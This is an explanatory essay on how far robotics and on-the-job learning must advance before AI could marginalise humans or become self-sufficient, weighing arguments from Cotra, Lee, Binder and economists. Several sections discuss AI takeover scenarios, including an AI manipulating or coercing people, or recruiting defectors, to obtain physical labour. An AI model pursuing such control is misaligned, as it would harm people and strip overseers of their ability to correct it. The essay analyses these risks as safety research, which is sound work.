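# How capable robots and on-the-job learning would have to become before AI could marginalise humans, and when that might happen

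## What would it mean for AI to marginalise humans, and why might robots matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer technical questions and carry out parts of scientific research. They do much less in the physical world, where people still keep computers running by building power stations, laying cables and replacing broken parts. Some people who think about the long-term risks of AI find this reassuring. They reason that humans will keep some control over what happens as long as machines depend on human labour, and that only robots that could do physical work and learn new tasks on the job would weaken that control. Others reply that people could lose most of their influence well before such robots exist.

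Marginalisation here means that humans stop shaping events because no person or machine needs their work, consent or cooperation any longer. The word covers several different losses, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same.

### What people could lose

Humans would be economically marginalised if their work stopped earning much, or stopped making much difference to what gets produced. *Research acceleration* (2026), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gives a small and partial idea of how this would look to an employer. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) for three months. The median answer to one version of the question was 40% of the team's headcount. This was not a plan to dismiss anyone, and OpenAI describes humans as still central to the work. Workers who lost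 their pay this way might still have votes, savings and the ability to make trouble.

Political and military marginalisation takes away that last ability. A ruler who needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep many of them willing to cooperate. If soldiers refuse an order to fire on a crowd, the order fails, but a government with enough armed machines would not face that refusal. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists uses of military robots that include carrying ammunition under fire, evacuating casualties, clearing mines, patrolling and, under remote control, attacking. Armies are a long way from doing without soldiers, and a remotely controlled weapon still needs an operator, but each job that passes to a machine reduces the number of people whose cooperation a commander needs.

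People can also lose political influence while everyone stays in work. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this would become possible long before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The AI in his example depends completely on human labour, but the people have power only if they can refuse its instructions together.

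Complete dispensability goes further than either of these: AI could carry on if there were no humans at all.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the sharpest version of complete dispensability, a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. It applies to a population of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead.

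Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace power lines, generators and buildings. To grow, they might at first make their software more efficient so they could run more copies on existing hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house the chips and add new sources of power. Over a longer period, they would have to do new science to find substitutes for materials that ran short and to protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

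The milestone depends on deployment as well as on what the technology can do. Suppose AI systems could direct robots well enough to build and maintain power stations, but people still did that job. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not be able to build the robots and get them into place before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might improvise a way out. She counts the dependence on deployment in the milestone's favour. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, with regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks delaying adoption within the industry by no more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects slower adoption will put the milestone later for the same level of technical ability.

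An AI population could be self-sufficient without being in control. It could still do as it was told, and humans could in principle own and govern an economy whose machines would survive without them. Conversely, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. She finds self-sufficiency a useful milestone largely because it shows whether AI systems that killed everyone would also be destroying themselves. She calls it a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, such as the number of people that a given AI population still needs.

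### Digital work and a flight of stairs

Robots matter to the argument because AI has advanced so unevenly. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and grades each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to a press account of the results relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

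The figure of a working week overstates how much the models can do reliably. Gains have come fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models much closer to useful than those of a year earlier. Figures from real workplaces are also lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% they completed in March. For an 80% success rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for badly specified assignments, and about nine minutes at Google.

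Almost any adult can use stairs and doorways without thinking. In March 2026 a writer for Quanta Magazine asked two roboticists whether their best-known humanoids, robots with roughly human arms, legs and proportions, could manage any set of stairs or any doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026). "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the robot Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was "totally solved".

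The word "any" is important in the question because a robot can get through a particular door some of the time, with preparation. Three months earlier, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot opening a self-closing door and going through it, one of a set of everyday challenges that also included using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, after engineers had collected up to about nine hours of data for most of the tasks.

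Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives AI agents a 66.3% success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and robots 12% on household tasks. These figures are often cited together, but the comparison deserves some caution because nobody matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty. A different choice of chores or computer tasks would have produced a different gap. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* also explains that the household figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, and not from robots working in people's homes.

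### Moravec's paradox

This mismatch is known as Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, so these feel effortless to us, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it feels hard. The pattern also appears within robotics. Fortune (2025) covered a conference where speakers pointed out that robots can do backflips, yet many still struggle to pick up a glass of water.

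Physical Intelligence's explanation relies less on prehistory. Language models learn from what people have written down, and people don't post detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because they can all do it already and can't fully describe how. Robots therefore need recordings of physical activity, which are scarce. Stanford University estimates that the largest collections contain about a million episodes, each a record of one attempt at one task, while developers train language models on trillions of words and word fragments.

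*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the paradox is not a very reliable guide to what comes next, and that nobody has ever tested it against a fair sample of tasks. Researchers leave out the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they find neither group interesting. The essay argues that the remaining tasks then look like a paradox. It also notes that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something machines could not do until deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, brought a sudden jump around 2012. This point about forecasting seems right to me only if the missing-data explanation is also right, since companies can set out to fix a shortage of data. The gap between digital and physical ability is real at present,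 but the paradox gives no reason to think it will last for any particular length of time.

### A robot sent to replace a pump

Suppose a cooling-water pump fails in a data centre, a building full of computers that run AI systems. An AI system reads the temperature and pressure records, concludes that a bearing has seized, orders a new pump and writes out the steps of the repair: cut the power, close the valves on either side, drain the pipe, undo the bolts, lift out the old pump, fit a new gasket and the new pump, open the valves, and check for leaks. Today's systems could probably write a decent version of that plan. The data centre's operator then sends a robot to carry it out.

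A robot has sensors, such as cameras, and actuators, which turn control signals into motion or force. Its actuators might include motors in the joints and a gripper at the end of the arm. A program called the robot policy, usually a trained neural network, turns the sensor readings into the next movement. Engineers often train policies for walking and balance through huge numbers of attempts in simulation. A newer kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements.

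To carry out the line "undo the bolts" in a plan, the policy has to choose an angle for the wrist, a grip on the wrench, and a push strong enough to move the bolt without making the wrench slip off. The plan specifies none of these, and a longer plan would not help much. Physical Intelligence compares the problem to learning the violin from instructions, where the student still has to practise however expert the instructions are. A robot is worse off than the student because it may lack even the basic skills that the instructions assume, such as picking up a tool.

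The operator could work around the missing skill with teleoperation, in which a remote technician watches through the robot's cameras and steers its arms. That might well fix the pump, but a human would still be doing the repair, so a building full of teleoperated robots is no evidence that anyone has become dispensable. Developers also use teleoperation to record the movements as training data for policies that will later run without the technician.

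Suppose the robot has practised on fifty pumps in a training hall. The failed pump comes from a different manufacturer, stands in a narrow corridor and has two of its bolts behind a pipe. Succeeding there would require generalisation, which is the ability to handle places, objects or tasks that were absent from the training data. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, found that developers rarely demonstrate it. For example, the robot that turned a key in a lock had not shown that it could open a different lock. The task in the review most like the pump job is connecting cables inside a desktop computer's case. Robots had plugged connectors into exposed ports, but as of February 2026 none had attempted the whole job inside the case, where space is tight and the view is poor.

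A robot may also meet a fault that nobody foresaw, such as a bolt that has rusted into its thread and whose head begins to round off under the wrench. A mechanic would notice the slip, stop, and try oil, then heat, then another tool. They would remember which of these loosened the bolt a little, and the next rusted bolt would take half the time. A policy that engineers trained beforehand and then froze may be able to recover from slips like those in its training data. Beyond that range, it is liable to repeat a movement that does not work, because failing does not change the policy. With online learning, the robot would improve from its own experience while in use. The AI system that wrote the plan can suggest heat, but heating a bolt is another physical skill that the robot may not have.

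Cotra sees two ways robots could come to handle such surprises. Developers could train them on so many odd cases that few remain, or AI systems could become generally competent enough to consult the manual and learn by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. She thinks AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job, even when the job is entirely digital. Lee expects companies to more often automate 95% to 99% of a job and keep a person for the rest.

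If Lee is right about pumps, the operator might need one technician instead of twenty, and the other nineteen would be looking for other work. The technician who stayed could have more bargaining power than before, because the cooling would eventually fail without her. If she and everyone else were gone, the robots could keep doing the easy repairs only until there were enough stuck bolts to shut the building down.

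## Is physical work, rather than planning, what keeps humans necessary?

An operator could have a perfect repair plan for every pump in the data centre and still lose the building to a few rusted bolts. People who expect humans to stay necessary think that AI as a whole is in the same position. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI runs on chips, power supplies and buildings, all of which wear out.
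2. Repairing them, and building more of them, is physical work.
3. People do that work, and machines can't yet do it without them.
4. So an AI that gets better only at planning will go on needing people.

### Upkeep

Hardly anyone disputes that the equipment wears out. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, compares the upkeep an AI population would need to the constant repairs a human body makes to stay alive. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies he thinks AI systems would have to master to survive without people, including fault diagnosis, supplies of spare parts, protection from the weather and the upkeep of semiconductor factories. He also suggests that full independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, but this is a weak forecast because it relies on difficulty ratings he got from language models.

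The work still depends heavily on people, even though machines already do so much of it. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that if farmers lost all their machinery, she thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without any people, yields would fall by 100%, because the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. Cotra thinks removing all humans would cut output by 100% in every major sector of the economy today.

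Lee has argued since at least 2014 that we should not expect a machine takeover. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised an article in which he gave five reasons. He later emphasised physical work more in his newsletter, Understanding AI, writing that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Driving is becoming an exception. In Cotra and Lee, he accepts that the driverless-taxi company Waymo now has working technology, though he expects it to take years to spread.

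One of Lee's readers compared superintelligent AI with the Europeans who arrived in North America. Lee replied that the Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they met, and that their big advantage, apart from diseases, was the cannons and muskets they brought with them. Without any tools or weapons, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. On this view, an AI with brilliant plans but no industry of its own would be like Europeans who had arrived with no tools or weapons.

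These points describe current AI, and the last step of the argument could fail because an AI that is good at planning could plan how to make better robots. Cotra expects that once AI systems do AI research better than people, they will produce successors that learn new skills from far less data, including the skills needed to operate robots, run mines and make chips. AI's independence from humans would then depend mainly on deploying it in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving similarly argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If they are right, people will still have to do physical work at first, but AI that plans well will shorten that period.

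### Testing things in the real world

Sarah Constantin's *Rethinking AI* gives a reason to expect that time to be long. She thinks papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to design things that work on the first try, so an AI can only master the physical world by interacting with it. For example, she is willing to bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without laboratory tests, however good the AI system AlphaFold becomes at predicting the shapes of proteins.

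Lee makes the same point about rockets. A million AI systems thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. In replies to readers of Understanding AI, he rejected the idea that enough computing power could make the tests unnecessary. He wrote that every simulation simplifies, and that engineers compare the results with a physical test to find out whether they have simplified in the right places. A supplier might also give the wrong specifications for a part, so that a rocket that flies in simulation fails in reality. One reader objected that engineers don't build trial skyscrapers to see whether they fall down, because they know enough about steel and concrete to simulate a new building and get it right the first time. The reader added that an AI could draw on all the test data that people have already collected.

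The skyscraper example works because builders have tested steel and concrete for generations and kept the results. Nobody has a record like that for a new way of making chips or a new kind of robot hand, so Lee is probably right that an AI would have to build and test those. But the reader also pointed out that the AI would still move faster than people if it needed few enough tests and ran enough of them in parallel.

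The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has proposed that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress, for related reasons. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a system such as a self-driving car has to encounter failures in real conditions before it can learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

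None of this shows that humans have to do the interacting. Constantin once assumed that nobody would put serious money into AI-trained robots, because conventional industrial robots were cheaper and chatbots were an easier way to profit. She changed her mind after investors put $675 million into the robot maker Figure AI and reportedly close to $300 million into Skild, which is developing a general model for controlling robots. Her claim about interaction is a reason to think AI will be slow to learn to manage without people, but not that it will never learn.

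### How far a few remaining tasks hold back output

If machines take over most physical work but not all of it, how much the remainder matters depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. A data centre without power, for example, can't make up for it with extra software or extra cables.

If machines took over everything except tasks that used to fill a share h of people's working time, producing the same amount as before would take only a share h of the workforce. Everyone else could move to the remaining tasks, so with a fixed number of workers, output could grow to 1/h times its original level before the economy ran short of labour. If 5% of the work remained, output could grow 20-fold. If 1% remained, it could grow 100-fold.

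The economy can therefore grow enormously while still depending completely on people. If only 1% of the work still needed humans, one million people from a workforce of 100 million could keep output at today's level. If those million people stopped working and nobody replaced them, output would fall to zero.

The calculation assumes that machines can supply everything else without limit, that people don't get any faster at the remaining tasks, and that every worker can do them. It also doesn't estimate how long the economy takes to reach the ceiling, and many economists expect the delay to occur during that period.

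Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the pair, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. But the slow tasks still limit total output by holding everything else back. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links, and Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

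This can lead to very modest forecasts. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper's estimates include output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. The paper's fastest scenario has annual growth reaching 13% by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he or she thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. A critic can accept that weak links exist and still expect machines to take them over quickly.

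Some of the work left to humans might not be a weak link. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Fortune (2026) quotes him as suggesting that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth". In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power, but growth wouldn't depend on them. Their wages would settle at about the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and workers' share of national income would fall towards zero.

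Restrepo's conclusion doesn't refute the argument from physical dependence, because he assumes AGI that can do all economically valuable work, which must include fixing pumps, rather than just all remote work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, also describe its predictions as applying to a world with AGI and abundant computing power. Restrepo's distinction is still useful, because what the last 5% consists of matters a great deal. If it is babysitting and live singing, industry can grow past 20 times its present size without any more people.

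### The last 1%

Binder thinks that a small set of tasks left unautomated would do little to slow growth. Workers who had lost their jobs could do them, and by the time the economy had grown 20-fold, people would probably have worked out how to automate them too. Lee thinks such tasks would keep a great many people essential, in work such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Robots might do 99% of such a job, but if the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the other 1%.

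The calculation of 1/h assumes that an hour of work is equally useful wherever the worker is. Lee's examples show why that can be wrong. Suppose a hundred remote mines have one mechanic each, and robots learn to do 99% of every mechanic's job. The remaining work adds up to one mechanic's job. But if a jammed rock crusher can't wait two days for a mechanic to arrive, each mine may still have to keep its own, who would be idle for most of the day.

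This supports Lee's point about people more than it weakens Binder's point about growth. If each mine grows, its mechanic has more jams to deal with. By the time the mines produce 100 times as much, all hundred mechanics are busy all day, and the economy reaches the ceiling from the simple calculation. The ceiling is lower if growth means opening new mines in new places, each with its own mostly idle mechanic. If a share h of the work is left to humans, and they are busy for only a fraction u of their time, output can rise to u/h times its original level. With 1% of the work left and mechanics busy a tenth of the time, output can grow tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

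Teleoperation would further strengthen Binder's argument, since one mechanic steering robots from a city could cover many mines, at least until a robot itself needed rescuing. His claim that people will automate the last tasks in time is more doubtful, because those tasks would be left over for being the hardest. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

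Nobody seems to know how many people the AI industry depends on. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions. She asked Lee whether millions of robots plus a few thousand people could do it in future. He said no, but couldn't say whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people. Cotra would like someone to go through the whole chain of production, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and count how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems.

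The number of people an AI needs matters for safety as well as for growth. An AI that needs ten million people has to keep a whole society functioning and willing to cooperate. Cotra points out that if it needs only a few hundred, it might get by with people who defect to its side or whom it coerces.

### Directing people instead of replacing them

AI could also get physical work done by telling people how to do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast physical production might grow, suggests that AI-directed human labour would probably come before fully automated factories. The AI would watch and advise each worker, much as in Lee's example of people with cameras and earpieces, but it could also coordinate many workers at once and change how whole factories operate.

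Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Good advice could make workers about twice as productive, since studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Good planning could make organisations about three times as productive, because top firms are already that far ahead of the average firm. People who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these three factors gives 12, which Forethought treats as roughly 10.

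That looks generous to me. Top firms are probably ahead partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the two gaps counts some of that advantage twice. They may also have better machinery, which an AI can't supply by instructing workers through an earpiece. On the other hand, Forethought allows that AI direction could make people more productive than today's best workers.

The extra manual workers can't raise the ceiling of 1/h either, because it already assumes that everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, but making workers more productive at those tasks can. If AI doubled what people got done on the last 5% of tasks by directing their work, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 40 times today's output.

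AI-directed labour puts more people to work, so it doesn't make people dispensable, but it could make each of them much easier to replace. The technician who stayed on at the data centre had bargaining power because nobody else could free the bolts. If an AI could talk any reasonably fit person through the job, she would be competing with all of them. How much easier she would be to replace depends on how much of her skill anyone can put into words.

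An AI also doesn't need a body to employ people. A reader of Understanding AI said that he could earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit, and that an AI could do the same. Another said that machines already direct Amazon's warehouse workers as they pick and pack goods. But directing people in a well-defined task is much easier than running an organisation. Binder compares watching Anthropic's Claude model run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

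The need for human physical work therefore gives people some protection against economic marginalisation, though less than the word "necessary" suggests. It could raise demand for manual workers for a while. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during an early boom in robot building. But wages depend on the supply of workers as well as the demand for them. If former office workers double the supply of manual labour and AI teaches them the trade, individual manual workers could be badly paid even if the economy couldn't do without them as a group.

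### Needed, but without much say

People can lose political power even while they are still necessary. Cotra thinks AI could take over before it was self-sufficient, and suggests that it might get physical help partly by manipulating or coercing people. Lee finds it hard to see how a hostile AI would build up a military force this way. He argues that large factories need permits, local officials want to meet whoever is in charge, and workers would realise what they were making and tell the government. He also doubts that an AI would be unusually persuasive, because people are most easily persuaded by someone they know and can meet in person.

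Lee's objections are strongest against an AI that acts alone and in secret, and don't help much if companies and governments openly put AI in charge of important systems. He accepts that people would then be in trouble if the AI turned against them, so he recommends never giving AI control of weapons and key infrastructure.

The European conquest of the Americas is also a less comforting example than he suggests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers and defeated the Aztec Empire with the help of many thousands of Indigenous allies. Cortés couldn't have won without these allies, but they didn't end up in charge.

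People also depend on machines, so a threat to stop work might not be one-sided. Jones points out that weak links could bring the dangers of AI forward even while they delay the benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. He has in mind someone who misuses a powerful AI to attack a virology laboratory or the financial system, and the financial attack would not require a robot. Workers who could shut down an AI's power supply might hesitate if the AI could do comparable damage to something they relied on.

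Some people want to keep AI dependent on human physical work. One of Lee's readers suggested a ban on robots dexterous enough to maintain themselves or other robots. Another thought it would be enough to require an operator on site, who might control up to ten repair robots. Yamakawa accepts that people could keep bargaining power by delaying the technologies that would make AI self-sustaining, but he warns that this could entrench a conflict with any AI that was meant to preserve itself. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because every country would have to keep refusing the robots even though an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be hugely profitable.

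People could also lose influence without any AI trying to take it from them, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because these systems needed human participation to function. People have some direct control as voters and consumers, and indirect influence because governments and companies need their work and cooperation. If AI gradually takes over human labour and decisions, both kinds of influence can weaken, and a loss in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, the owners of AI companies could use their economic power to gain political power, then change the rules in their favour. Much of this could happen before robots can do physical jobs such as changing a pump.

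Binder worries about what happens to governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and Binder thinks full automation could put every state in that position.

His scenario includes machines that fight and run factories, so automating cognitive work alone would produce only part of it. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might stop caring about ordinary workers' incomes long before it could do without human soldiers.

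The comparison with oil states nevertheless weakens the argument that people will be safe as long as their physical work is needed. People have to maintain the wells, load the tankers and build the cities, and in the Gulf monarchies migrants without a vote do much of that work. The rulers need labour every day, but they can choose whose labour to use and they don't need the workers' taxes. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may protect people even when a government needs them less.

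Physical dependence is therefore a weak defence against political marginalisation. It gives real power only to workers who can stop work together and can't be quickly replaced, and robots would take that power away. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect robots to make employers less reliant on human workers and less responsive to their needs, and to make people more dependent on robot owners for goods and services.

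### Machines that are not robots

An AI population might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can reproduce. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that an AI civilisation might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Forethought puts nanotechnology last in its sequence, after robot factories, though it says AI might develop it sooner. It expects machines to shrink because smaller objects have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material and grow faster.

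Bacteria are very small and reproduce quickly from cheap materials, but that doesn't prove anyone could design a version that builds power stations. Forethought concedes that organisms as simple as bacteria might not be able to progress from copying themselves to making complex machines. Constantin doesn't believe that a language model trained only on public or purchased digital data will invent molecular nanotechnology.

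Lee doesn't rule the idea out, but he thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of work. He draws a comparison with flight, where aeroplanes beat birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Human bodies can also do things that no manufactured robot can, such as heal a cut finger.

Even if Cotra is right, the research would have to start with physical work in laboratories. An AI would still need people to do that work, but it might need only a few research teams instead of tens of millions of miners, electricians and mechanics. That would make the route important if it were feasible, but so far the evidence that it is feasible is mostly the existence of living things.

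AI's need for human physical work is a much stronger reason to think it couldn't do without people entirely than to think people would keep their pay or political power. AI systems that relied on people for 1% of essential repairs could grow rich and govern the world, but they couldn't last long without those people. That would be true even if the people were obedient and had no political power, because they would still be doing the repairs. To end that need, machines would have to do the repairs well enough to keep themselves running too.

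## How much physical ability would be enough?

A robot could repair pumps well enough to be useful, to be cheaper than a mechanic, or to keep a data centre running without any human mechanics. People who say humans will matter until robotics is "mature" could mean any of these levels, and many years of engineering might separate them.

### Taking the people away

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to the output of a sector of the economy if all the humans in it disappeared. A sector reaches adequacy when the machines left behind would still produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the humans. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use a computer alone,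 because a human partner could at best agree with all its moves.

A factory where people and AI together make 1,000 silicon wafers a day would reach adequacy once it could make even ten a day without the people. It would reach parity if it could make 400 a day without the people but only 300 without the AI, and supremacy if it could make 1,010 without the people. "Full automation" can fall well short of supremacy. Cotra has used the phrase for AI research that would slow down by less than 25% if a company fired all its technical staff, which she places somewhat beyond parity.

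A definition of parity has to specify what losing the AI means, because factories were full of machines long before modern AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecast from an AI safety group, puts parity at the point where firing all the humans in a field would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. By that definition, a factory that lost its AI would keep its conveyors and preprogrammed arms, so parity in manufacturing is harder to reach than if every machine counted as AI. Parity also can't come before adequacy, because losing the AI can't cut output by more than 100%.

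Cotra applies the thresholds to AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants. AI production can't reach adequacy until every essential step does, though no step has to reach parity. Unaided machines might mine quartz at 80% of the normal rate and run power stations at 60%, but if they couldn't service the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, chip output would eventually fall to zero.

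It also matters how long people are absent. A solar farm might generate power for months with nobody on site, and some factories already run with no one inside. Either could pass a one-night test but still fail within a year, so a fair test would have to continue after the spare parts ran out.

Self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself after every human had died, requires a bit more than adequacy. Suppose a million robots last four years each, and without people they can build only 100,000 new ones a year. They have reached adequacy, because production is above zero. But 250,000 robots wear out in the first year, the remaining robots build fewer replacements, and eventually none are left. For the population to sustain itself, the average robot has to contribute enough work to build and equip at least one successor before it wears out, and more than one if the population is to grow.

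Self-sufficiency requires much less than supremacy. Cotra thinks machines with supremacy in AI production would also beat people at almost any physical goal with a measurable result, such as mining ore or sending something into space. By then, every country would depend on a fully automated military. Redwood Research's milestone combines parity in AI production with parity in winning wars, and allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories. Redwood Research gives mid-2032 as Cotra's median date for parity in AI production alone.

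Nobody is likely to notice when a sector reaches adequacy. Cotra makes this point about AI research, where no company would hand the work to AI systems that could barely do it, and it applies at least as well to a chip factory that costs billions of dollars. Companies will keep workers for as long as they add more value than they cost, so a factory could still be full of workers after its machines became able to run without them.

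### How many people would be left

The number of people an AI population needs is a finer measure of physical ability. Cotra puts that number in the tens of millions today. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra raises an extreme case in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do all the physical work. Lee thinks the work would take tens of millions of people.

He argues for the larger number by pointing out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need people at all. It could use a thousand bad humanoids that broke down every week, and constantly repair or replace them. Bad robots are only a serious obstacle if the work requires a huge number of bodies.

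These are guesses, and a proper count would have to specify the size of the AI population first. Suppose 30 million people maintain today's AI systems, the AI industry grows tenfold, and automation cuts the labour per chip by 90%. The industry would still need 30 million people. An AI could reduce its dependence on people by running on fewer chips, but only up to a point, because a chip factory needs many of its specialists whether it makes a thousand chips or a million.

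A count should also record how hard each person is to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If that is right, an AI could depend more heavily on ten thousand of these specialists than on ten million people it could direct through an earpiece. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on what the specialists know, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover it by trial and error.

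She also expects a period, described in Planned Obsolescence, when robots do most of the work, humans do odd jobs, and it is unclear how irreplaceable those last humans are.

### What the work consists of

Binder has done something close to a count, although he counts tasks rather than people and looks at a whole industrial economy rather than at AI alone. He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He then replaces the human labour with robots and chips, and calculates which mix of industries would let the economy reproduce itself fastest. The resulting economy makes a lot of buildings, machinery, electrical equipment and computers but almost no consumer goods, and it doesn't need waiters, doctors or babysitters.

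In July 2026 Binder asked what the remaining workers would actually do all day. He took the occupations that this economy needs and split them into activities using O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each job. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities into five categories:

| Category | Share of the work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary in this economy, or possible to do remotely (two categories) | More than half | Collecting data, paperwork, coordinating a plant |
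| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck, controlling a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Assembling parts, laying pipe, replacing a pump |

Only the last category clearly needs something like arms and hands. To replace a crane operator, a company could add sensors to the crane and connect its controls to an AI. Fixed sensors could do much of the perception work, and drones or four-legged robots could take readings in places that are hard to reach.

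Half of the manual work is in factories, where designers can remove a lot of the variation that robots handle badly. Another 32% is outdoors, in places such as construction sites, where machines have to move around and withstand the weather. The other 18%, or about 6% of all the work, is in occupations that install, maintain and repair things. Binder considers these the hardest to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and the broken part is often somewhere cramped, as with the failed pump that has two bolts behind a pipe.

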